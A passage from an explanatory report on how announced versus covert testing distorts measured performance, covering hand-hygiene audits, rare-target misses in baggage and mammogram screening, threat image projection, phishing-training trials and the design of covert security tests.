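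| Group | Open auditors | Covert observers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 85.8% | 45.1% | 40.7 |
| Physicians | 73.2% | 54.2% | 19.0 |
| Surgery | 91.0% | 45.7% | 45.3 |
| General medicine | 85.0% | 58.9% | 26.1 |
| Emergency | 73.8% | 43.9% | 29.9 |

The overall gap of 34 points is slightly too large because the auditors and the students watched different mixes of nurses and physicians. Physicians made up 54% of the students' observations of these two groups but only 21% of the auditors'. With the students' mix, the auditors would have recorded a rate of about 79%, leaving a gap of 29 points.

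The open audits also ranked the groups in the wrong order. Nurses scored well above physicians in the open audits, and surgery scored highest of the three services. In the covert audits, nurses scored below physicians, and surgery scored well below general medicine. The hospital had been running campaigns aimed at its physicians because of the open scores. Kovacs-Litman and colleagues suggest that nurses, who stay on one ward, notice a visiting auditor sooner than physicians, who come and go. Their data can't distinguish this from the possibility that nurses notice auditors no more often than physicians but change their behaviour more when they do.

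Even when the observer is covert, staff are still influenced by colleagues who can see them. Trainees cleaned their hands 79.5% of the time when a senior physician did, and 18.9% of the time when the senior physician did not. Colleagues are also present on ordinary days, so an estimate of routine behaviour should include their influence but not an auditor's.

In a German study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring and improving adherence*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) fitted an intensive care unit with Wi-Fi dispensers and had a trained student hold ten announced observation sessions. The student recorded 70% compliance. Staff cleaned their hands more often during the sessions than at the same hours on other days, and the rate fell back to its usual level as soon as a session ended.

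Rahe and colleagues reduce the observed compliance rate by 24% to estimate that unobserved compliance was about 53%. Their arithmetic is doubtful, because they report averages of 3.9 cleanings per patient per hour with the observer present and 2.6 without. That is a reduction of a third, which would put unobserved compliance nearer 47%. Both estimates assume that staff needed to clean their hands equally often on days with and without an observer. The evidence that hand cleaning rose during the sessions is much stronger than the evidence for an exact rate of unobserved compliance.

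The size of the effect also depends on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded hand-hygiene compliance of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years, compared with the student's 70%. Being watched made staff clean their hands more often, but the amount of disinfectant they used each time barely changed.

Open audits might also give high rates because auditors record generously, but a comparison in São Paulo counts against this as the main explanation. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that when a human observer and an electronic system monitored an intensive care unit during the same sessions, the human recorded a lower compliance rate, 64.7% against 70.6%. With no observer present, the electronic rate was 40.3%. Some of that drop may come from differences in the work staff were doing, since the system ran all day and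 night.

Other hospitals have found gaps that vary widely. Studies from before 2009 found differences in hand hygiene compliance of 7 to 16 percentage points between open and covert observation, and some later ones found 30 to 34, according to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*. Kovacs-Litman and colleagues cite a study in which medical students observing covertly recorded 44.1% compliance and the ward's auditors recorded 94.1%. A hospital therefore can't correct its score from open observation by subtracting a standard amount.

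### The Hawthorne effect

Researchers call this change in behaviour under observation the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago. In the usual account of experiments there in the 1920s and early 1930s, workers produced more when the lighting improved and also when it got worse, supposedly because of the attention. The experiments are weak evidence for this. In the best-known later trial, the researchers studied a handful of women, changed their pay and rest breaks along with other working conditions, and replaced two of them partway through. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original lighting data and found weaker signs of an effect, but not the dramatic pattern in the usual account.

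The hospital studies are better evidence because they compare the same behaviour in the same period with and without a visible observer, and some use a machine to count in both conditions. But the size of the effect in hospitals is a poor guide to its size at an X-ray machine, because cleaning one's hands is easy and everyone on a ward knows how to do it. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a 2024 expert review, lists ease of compliance among the factors that affect the size of the Hawthorne effect, along with low baseline compliance and frequent opportunities for observation. An alert screener can easily do a more thorough pat-down, but alertness helps less if the bomb is hard to see in the image.

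### What a warned score is good for

When staff know about a test, their score shows what they can do when they are alert, which is d1 in the formula for a partly recognised test. The Toronto auditors may have been right that staff cleaned their hands 84% of the time while being watched, but the hospital would be wrong to treat that as the rate on an ordinary day.

A score from a test that staff knew was coming is best treated as a rough upper reference point. Staff who have seen the plan, like the two guards at Y-12, may score higher than alertness alone would allow. Nerves can also lower the score. Screeners told the TSA that parts of their annual certification test caused needless anxiety and hurt their performance. Pass rates rose in 2015 after the agency allowed practice runs and spread the test over the year, but GAO's account does not show whether this was because screeners were calmer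 or because the test was easier.

Scores from tests that staff were warned about are most useful when compared with scores from covert ones. If screeners miss a fake bomb even when they know one is coming, telling them to pay attention won't help much, and the fault probably lies in the equipment, the procedure or their skill. If they find it when warned and miss it otherwise, they already have the skill. Rahe and colleagues drew that conclusion about staff in their intensive care unit, where more training seemed unlikely to help people who did the right thing whenever someone was watching. Running the same scenario with and without a warning would also have given the TSA's testers some evidence for the root cause they assigned to each failure.

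## Why rare threats are missed more often than test threats

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A test that contains more threats than an ordinary day can therefore overstate how well staff routinely detect threats, even when nobody has warned them about the test.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe illustrates the effect of rarity with X-ray images of bags (WBUR, 2011). If 20 of 40 bags contained a gun or knife, a typical participant in his experiments would miss about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags were among 1,000, the participant would miss eight or nine. An agency that tested its screeners on the smaller set would report a detection rate of 80%, although the same people would catch only 55% to 60% of the weapons in the larger one.

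### Rare targets in the laboratory

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in a mock baggage task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did. Twelve people each searched 2,000 displays at the 1% level, so the higher figure is based on about 240 tools.

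The volunteers could look at each display for as long as they liked, so the tools stayed in view even if their attention lapsed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the same pattern with road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

### The same ability and fewer detections

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, shows how people can catch fewer threats without getting any worse at recognising them. Suppose each bag gives a screener some amount of evidence that it holds a threat. The amount varies from bag to bag but is higher on average for threats. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for threats and the average for harmless bags, in standard deviations. It measures how well the screener can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how much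 evidence the screener demands before stopping a bag, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of bag, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the detection rate, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

A screener with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% when the response criterion (c) is 0. If c rises to 1, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2%, even though the screener's ability to distinguish threats from harmless items is unchanged.

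Raising the criterion makes sense when threats are rare and all mistakes count equally. Among 10,000 bags, 100 of them with threats, the screener at c = 0 misses 16 threats and stops about 1,570 harmless bags. At c = 1 the screener misses 50 threats but stops only about 225 harmless bags, so the total number of mistakes drops from nearly 1,600 to 275. At prevalence p, the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes is

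c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

If a missed threat and an unnecessary bag search are equally bad, the best criterion for this screener is 0 when half the bags hold threats and about 2.3 when 1% do. At 2.3, the screener would catch only one threat in ten. But a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary search. If it were 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be 0 again.

If prevalence moves the criterion, very common threats should move it in the opposite direction from rare ones. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment that tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags held a target. False alarms increased, as predicted. But people did not rush their frequent "target present" answers, which is evidence against the idea that the prevalence effect comes only from people getting used to one answer and giving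 it too fast.

### Are the misses just hasty answers?

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people miss rare targets because they respond too hastily. They suspected that people often notice a rare target just after pressing the key for "absent". Twenty young adults searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half of them could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

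| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The people with the correction key at first missed rare tools about as often as the others did, but they then corrected most of those misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. That conclusion goes further than their data, because misses after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare. With only ten people in the group, a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

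Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, replied that when the search is hard, people still miss rare targets more often even if they can correct their answers. They cited a 2009 experiment by Van Wert and others. Wolfe's group had also tried "speeding tickets", a penalty for answering too fast, and people still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that those participants may have just waited before starting to search.

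Both sides can be right about the displays they used. In Fleck and Mitroff's pictures, the objects did not overlap and were easy to tell apart once a viewer had looked at them properly. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout, which suggests that viewers were seldom in doubt and that their criterion for reporting a target made little difference. A large share of their errors came from pressing the wrong key. In a crowded X-ray image, a screener can look straight at a bomb component and decide that it is part of a radio. A button to rewind the belt would help screeners correct slips but would do little to prevent this kind of misidentification.

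More recent work points to other causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) found that, with moving displays, people missed rare targets because they needed more evidence before reacting to an object, not because they gave up early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering lowers sensitivity (d′), so telling people to be more suspicious would not fix it.

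The effect also depends on whether people learn how they are doing. In Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma. With full feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the pictures showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, they missed more at 50%, but the difference was not significant. Airport screeners may still miss more threats when threats are rare, even though a screener who misses a real bomb component is unlikely to hear about it. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and their participants without the correction key still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. Those participants were told in advance how common the tools would be, which may have had the same effect as feedback, and every screener knows that bombs are rare.

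### Professionals at work

Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave 125 newly trained TSA officers five blocks of image searches. Threats appeared in at most 5% of the images in some blocks and in half of them in others. The officers missed more threats when threats were rare, and their criterion shifted, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a threat. Because the officers were new, it remains unclear how screeners with years at a checkpoint would do.

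The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a breast cancer clinic. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, under fictitious names and dates of birth. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists had consented to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

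The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight by at least one. Some of the 50 cancers came from scans that a radiologist had originally passed as clear, so the two figures are useful for comparing the settings but don't show the clinic's usual miss rate.

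The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence, however, because the laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. This argument is not fully convincing, because hospital staff with real patients clean their hands much more often when they can see an auditor.

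False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combined with the miss rates, the formulas give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, radiologists who caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic should have flagged about 10% of the healthy cases, but they flagged 20%. Part of the gap may therefore reflect closer attention in the laboratory, although 50 healthy cases are too few to say how much. The result still counts against Fleck and Mitroff's expectation that radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, would avoid the effect because they don't work in a rush.

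### Some threats are much rarer than others

A particular threat may hardly ever appear in a test even when threats as a group are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search virtual luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

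The Association for Psychological Science puts the sample at about 200 million searches, Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) puts it at more than 20 million, and the paper's abstract mentions only "millions of trials". Chance is not a serious worry at any of these sizes. A better objection is that players have had little practice in recognising items they rarely see. The game data therefore combine the effects of low expectation and poor knowledge, and poor knowledge would lower d′ rather than raise c.

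Detection in the game rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. When a testing programme keeps reusing a few mock bombs, they become common items, which are easier to find.

### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which tests screeners and is meant to counter the prevalence effect. TIP merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag the threat. The system records the answer and shows the screener whether it was correct. The TIP hit rate is the share of projected threats that a screener catches. Screeners know that the system exists but not which bags it will alter. Under EU rules, those who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test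 before they go back to screening.

TIP therefore measures people during their normal work, with real queues and real luggage, but it also makes threats more common in that work. Suppose it adds a fictional threat to one bag in 50, while real bombs turn up in fewer than one bag in a million. The screener now works at a prevalence of about 2%, so the criterion should fall.

If screeners could not tell a projected bomb from a real one, they would apply the same criterion to both, and the TIP hit rate would be a fair estimate of how well they catch real bombs of the same kind while the system was on. It would still overstate detection at a checkpoint without TIP. Frequent covert tests work in a similar way, so San Francisco airport's high detection rate may have depended partly on continued testing.

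Screeners can tell some projected threats from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images from its machines. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. In others, it was in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images showed loose items in trays. Screeners judged 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

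Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the TIP hit rate, 88% at this airport, probably overstates detection of real threats. Unrealistic images can explain only a little of the overstatement. Even if screeners caught every one of them, they would still have to catch about 82% of the rest to average 88%. The 34% figure is probably higher than the share of images screeners recognise as unrealistic on the job, since the raters had just had an hour's instruction in what to look for and could press a button to reveal the threat. On the other hand, screeners seldom see real explosives, so they may not know when a fake one looks wrong.

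Familiarity with the test images could matter more. The airport's machines projected each fictional threat about 376 times a year on average, across all its screeners. After a few years, a screener may recognize much of the image library.

TIP scores are more reliable for comparing screeners with one another. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test of threat detection. But a hit rate alone can't separate ability from willingness to flag bags. A screener can raise it by sending more harmless bags for a secondary search, so an airport that wants to know which screeners detect threats best also has to count those bags.

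It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at catching real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success in the laboratory with a method closer to TIP, which spread extra targets through the task, again with feedback.

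The results from breast screening are discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieves. In *Perception in screening mammography* (2013), placing two obvious cancers shortly before two subtle ones did not help people find the subtle ones. Similarly, seeing a gun on top of a purse may not help a screener find a well-hidden bomb. According to CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, projected threats probably can't yet look real enough to make screeners feel that threats are more common.

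US airports could have supplied a lot of evidence on this, but the TSA did not collect it properly. GAO found that some airports' TIP results were missing in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, because of incompatible software and machines that could not upload scores automatically. The TSA had not done a national analysis of the results it did have.

Even complete TIP data would measure only the X-ray operator's performance. A checkpoint can fail most of its covert tests even if its operator scores well on projected bombs, because a tester may carry the device through the metal detector and pat-down instead.

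## Phishing exercises and what training changes

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into handing over a password or installing malicious software. In a phishing exercise, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations and logs who clicks the link and who reports the message. Staff usually know that exercises happen but not when, so each email is a covert test. Software sends the emails and logs the responses, so an employer can test thousands of people every month. It can also choose at random who gets training and compare them with the rest, which isn't possible with the published airport records.

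Many employers use embedded training, in which anyone who clicks the link in a simulated phishing email lands on a web page that says the email was a test and explains the warning signs.

Phishing exercises are usually scored by click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. This is the nearest equivalent of a miss rate, but people who don't click have not necessarily detected the phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a large research university. Where the software tracked opening, staff opened only about 35% of the emails, so most of those who didn't click probably never saw the link.

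### Trained and untrained staff

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, through eight monthly exercises in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups. People in the control group who clicked a phishing link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or an interactive quiz, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

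The trained groups' average click rate was about 12%, 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's rate of nearly 14%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for the emails people received and their earlier mistakes, Ho and colleagues estimate that being in a trained group lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

Only people who clicked saw a training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. The trial therefore measures the effect of running such a programme, which may be much smaller than the effect of studying the material.

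Staff who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than staff who saw one but didn't complete it. Staff who completed a static page showed no such reduction. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence that the session's quiz taught people something, because if completion only reflected conscientiousness, staff who completed static pages should have done better too. But completing the quiz required answering every question, while completing a static page only required pressing a button at the bottom, so completing the quiz may have been a better sign of conscientiousness.

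The earlier large field trial found that training made staff slightly more likely to click on phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company that sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The half of staff eligible for training clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the other half clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. False reassurance could explain the higher click rate, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

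Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training given before a phishing email rather than after someone clicked on one. At a US financial technology firm, 12,049 employees watched lectures, and about half of them also did interactive exercises. Another 462 received no training until after the trial. Each employee then received one test email. The click rate was 10.5% for trained staff and 9.8% for untrained staff, a difference that was not statistically significant.

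The untrained group is too small to support the unqualified conclusion in the paper's title. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of training to 3.5 points against it, so it includes the 1.7-point benefit at the hospital. The trial is more useful as a warning about early results. In an earlier poster covering about 4,000 staff, Rozema and Davis said that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full trial, 9.9% of staff with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

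A follow-up by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find a small benefit from embedded training. But according to Ho and colleagues, trained staff did no better than staff who only received emails warning of consequences for failing future exercises. If so, a reminder may provide most of the benefit of the training.

### The choice of email

In the hospital trial, the choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. The table gives click rates for five of the ten emails. The trained figure is the average of the four trained groups.

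| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all staff, click rates ranged from 1.8% for the password email to 30.8% for the vacation email. If an employer that had been sending everyone the vacation email sent the password email to one person in 17 instead, its overall click rate would fall by 1.7 points, as much as training achieved. The subject of an email is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Another email about staff benefits, on open enrolment, had a click rate of 7.6%.

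A falling click rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the emails stay equally difficult. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier field studies reported declines over time without a true control group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. The TSA's changing scenarios cause the same problem for airport detection rates. Rozema and Davis also warn that a firm with a target click rate of about 2% may reach it by deliberately sending easy emails.

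The hospital and company trials avoid this problem by comparing trained and untrained staff on the same emails, sent to different people in different orders. Most employers don't keep an untrained group, so they need another way to tell whether this year's emails were as hard as last year's.

NIST (2023) describes the NIST Phish Scale as a method for rating how hard it is for people to detect a phishing email. Raters look for cues, such as spelling mistakes and suspicious links, and judge how well the email's premise fits the recipient's work. An email with few cues and a close fit is rated hard to detect. Such ratings are needed to interpret click rates, which range from 3.2% to 49.3% in NIST's slides under the heading "Contextualizing click rates".

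Rozema and Davis used the scale to sort 19 emails into three classes. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones, as the ratings predicted. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from a trial of 12,511 people, because the comparison of difficulty rests on only 19 emails. One or two unusually tempting emails in the hard class could account for much of the gap, and the statistical test treated every recipient as an independent observation.

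The three classes are also coarse. Average click rates roughly doubled from easy to hard, whereas the hospital's strongest email drew about 17 times as many clicks as its weakest. An employer that sends only "hard" emails could still see click rates vary widely from one exercise to the next. Rozema and Davis doubt that the scale will remain useful as attackers use AI to write emails without the usual mistakes. If almost every phishing email has few cues, raters will have to rely mainly on how well its premise fits the recipients.

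Test emails also differ from real ones because employers set their filters to let them through. At UC San Diego Health, technicians got this setting wrong for one control group in each of two months, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the test emails. Ho and colleagues rightly excluded those groups, but the mishap suggests that the hospital was testing staff on messages that its filter would normally have stopped. Real phishing emails reach staff only if they get past the filter, and those emails may be harder or easier to recognise than the ones it stops.

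### Learning what an exercise looks like

Staff who see many exercises can also learn to recognise them, perhaps from the sender's address, the link's web address or the vendor's writing style. As with airport tests that screeners recognise, the score improves even if nobody gets better at spotting real attacks. For example, if staff click on 10% of the test emails they don't recognise and none of those they do, learning to recognise 40% of the tests would cut the click rate from 10% to 6%.

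This could explain some of the small benefit in the hospital trial. The training pages told people that they had fallen for an exercise, whereas the control group saw only an error page, so trained staff had more opportunity to learn what the hospital's exercises looked like. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the training itself supplies the information. The warnings in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* have a similar weakness, since an employee warned of consequences for failing an exercise has a reason to look out for exercises in particular.

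Warning banners can reveal to staff that an email is part of an exercise. The company that Lain and colleagues studied put a warning above the test emails for two-thirds of the participants. The third without a banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. But the company did not add these banners to suspicious real emails that its filter had let through. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have associated the banner with training exercises. The experiment is good evidence that banners reduce clicks on test emails, but their effect on real phishing could be smaller.

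Employees can also find out about a phishing test by asking. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), nine employees asked the support team whether a test email was real phishing. The team told them about the exercise and asked them not to tell colleagues. The year-long programme in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sent its emails at random times during the month, as part of a design meant to stop staff from warning one another.

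None of the three large trials reports how many people thought an email was an exercise, so the size of the problem is unknown. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking in one exercise, and seeing the training page, raised the chance of clicking in the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, with a larger increase when the two emails used similar persuasion cues. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly learn to recognise familiar test emails, since that should make them less likely to click on a similar one. However, the study was not randomised, and a person who is easily swayed by an apparent order from a manager may click on both emails regardless of what the training page taught.

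### Reports and early warnings

The best argument for phishing exercises may be that they give staff practice in reporting, which click rates don't measure. Even a low click rate leaves an employer exposed, since an attacker may need only one victim, and 56% of the hospital staff clicked at least once in eight months. A prompt report lets the security team block the same message before other people open it.

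Lain and colleagues studied a button for reporting phishing that the company gave to about 21,000 employees. Reports continued at a steady rate for 15 months. In the last five months, staff reported real phishing emails 918 times, and the company traced these reports to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Reports of real attacks are stronger evidence of practical value than any click rate. The workload was modest because software sorted most of the reports, leaving IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

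Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of staff reports at 68%, but that figure appears to include reports of the company's own test emails. Of the 7,191 other emails that staff reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so about 18% were dangerous. Staff reports were still useful for warning of attacks, but reports of emails that weren't tests were right much less often than 68% of the time.

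The speed of reporting also matters. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues calculate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, and that "with high probability" at least one would arrive in the first five minutes. If reports arrive independently, that probability is about 93% with 25 reports and 57% with 8.

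A report also has to come before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and first click for 17 emails that drew both. The report came first for nine of them, typically giving the security team about half an hour, so they suggest that defences would need to respond automatically.

It is less clear that exercises or training cause people to report more. The training at the financial firm had no significant effect on reporting, and Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised reporting in the next exercise by 0.8 percentage points. Staff reported only 5.6% of test emails overall. Lain and colleagues found that people who got positive feedback on a report went on to report more. But the group without positive feedback included some people who had reported only legitimate emails, so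 the two groups may have differed in skill or interest from the start.

All three trials also sent test emails to their untrained groups, so they can show what training adds to an exercise, but not whether the exercises themselves keep people alert. An employer could test that by leaving a randomly chosen group out of its exercises for a year and then sending everyone the same unfamiliar test email.

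## Designing and scoring covert tests of people

Phishing software can pick recipients at random, send them all the same email and log every click. A checkpoint test relies on people to choose the place, build the fake bomb, carry it and write down what happened. Any of these people can distort the detection rate, and most rules for covert tests exist to prevent that.

### Testers and secrecy

Zenko recommends that testers be independent, arrive unannounced and attack as a motivated adversary would. Independence makes it harder for staff to recognise the testers and excludes testers who want their colleagues to pass. TSA guidance from 2016 and 2017 accordingly bars local teams from recruiting testers at the airport they will test.

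Most of the cost of covert testing is travel and labour. GAO found that the TSA's headquarters programme sent out about 30 people in six teams every week. They were screeners and supervisors from other airports, so they knew the TSA's procedures and were independent of the airport they tested, though not of the TSA.

Outsiders may be less skilled than a real attacker. Zenko reports that John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, told Congress that his auditors had no "specialized background or training". That weakens the complaint that only a super terrorist could have done what they did, and it means that a trained attacker might have done at least as well.

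Few people should know about a test in advance, because each of them could warn the staff. According to the TSA, its Inspection office tells local police on the morning that testing begins, for safety, and tells local TSA managers only after it has started. GAO's auditors instead saw testers tell the airport's TSA director immediately before the first test. Both practices leave little time for a leak to spread. Testers also prepare a detailed story about the purpose of their trip, in case a screener asks.

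Telling fewer people about a test makes it more dangerous, since an officer who doesn't know may treat a fake bomb as real. A dated list of everyone who knew would at least make a leak like the NetHub email easier to trace.

### Times and places

Staff can't predict tests held at random times, and choosing places at random also stops testers from favouring convenient or promising ones. The TSA tells its local coordinators to vary the hour and the day of the month. Varying times by hand is weaker than drawing them at random, because a coordinator may still avoid the busiest hours, when screeners are most likely to miss something.

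For *Facility Security* (2026), GAO investigators tried to enter nonpublic areas at 16 medical sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and got in at eight. They made these attempts as they saw opportunities, rather than selecting areas at random. The results show that some treatment rooms and storage areas were open to intruders, but not that half of all nonpublic areas were, because the areas investigators tried were probably easier to enter than most.

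Random selection is expensive when the sites are far apart. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) reviewed covert tests in which US border officials tried to smuggle nuclear and radiological material past their own inspectors. The officials ran 144 tests at 86 of 655 locations over eight fiscal years, an average of 18 a year. At that pace, testing every location once would take about 36 years. The $1 million budget also had to cover other covert tests at the border, according to Nextgov's *GAO to CBP* (2014).

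Seaports, airports and land crossings differed in how often they stopped the material. A programme this small should therefore sample each type separately and weight each result by that type's share of traffic. Otherwise, the national rate will depend on how many seaports happened to be in the sample.

### Choosing the attacks

Testers who choose their own attacks may keep using ones that are easy to stage. Choosing test items based on an assessment of likely threats prevents this, and GAO has criticised both the TSA's Security Operations office and the border programme for not doing so. According to HSToday, GAO also recommended that the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which oversees the guards at US government buildings, adopt a strategy for choosing its test scenarios.

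A threat assessment requires secret intelligence, which Security Operations did not use when it designed its tests. An assessment can also be wrong about what attackers will do next. Even a good one does not determine how often to test each kind of attack, and the overall score depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose a safeguard catches 90% of attacks of an easy type and 20% of attacks of a hard type. If a share w of attacks are of the easy type, the overall detection rate is

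0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

Suppose a safeguard catches 90% of easy attacks and 20% of hard ones. A programme that tests both types equally often gives it a score of 55%. If real attackers choose the hard type nine times in ten, the safeguard catches only 27% of them. If they always choose it, the safeguard catches 20%.

Past counts give usable weights for some threats, such as pocketknives that visitors forget they are carrying, because those visitors don't choose the knife to suit the checkpoint. But an attacker who studies the checkpoint chooses according to the detection rates, so w changes whenever those rates do, and no fixed mix can represent that attacker for long. If the agency raised detection of the hard type to 95%, an informed attacker would switch to the other type, where the rate is 90%.

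An agency can instead report a worst-case figure, the lowest detection rate among the types it tested (20% in the example). The overall rate can't fall below this figure, no matter how attackers divide their attempts between the two types.

An improvement can also show up in the worst-case figure but not in the average. Suppose screeners can shift effort from the easy type to the hard one, gaining a percentage point of detection on the hard type for each point they lose on the easy one. If they gave up 35 points on the easy type, they would catch 55% of each. The score on an even mix would still be 55%, but the detection rate for an attacker who knew the checkpoint's weakness would rise from 20% to 55%.

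This figure doesn't cover types of attack that nobody tested, and it is too pessimistic if attackers don't know which type works best. An attacker may also accept a higher risk of being caught in order to use a deadlier weapon, so the types being compared should be about equally harmful. The TSA's Inspection office partly deals with this by testing only attacks that would kill people if they were real.

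Chance also lowers the worst-case figure. If the screeners' true detection rate is 50% for each of five types, and testers try each type 20 times, the lowest of the five results will average about 37%. The agency should therefore retest the type with the lowest result and use only the new results to estimate the detection rate for that type.

### Keeping the difficulty fixed

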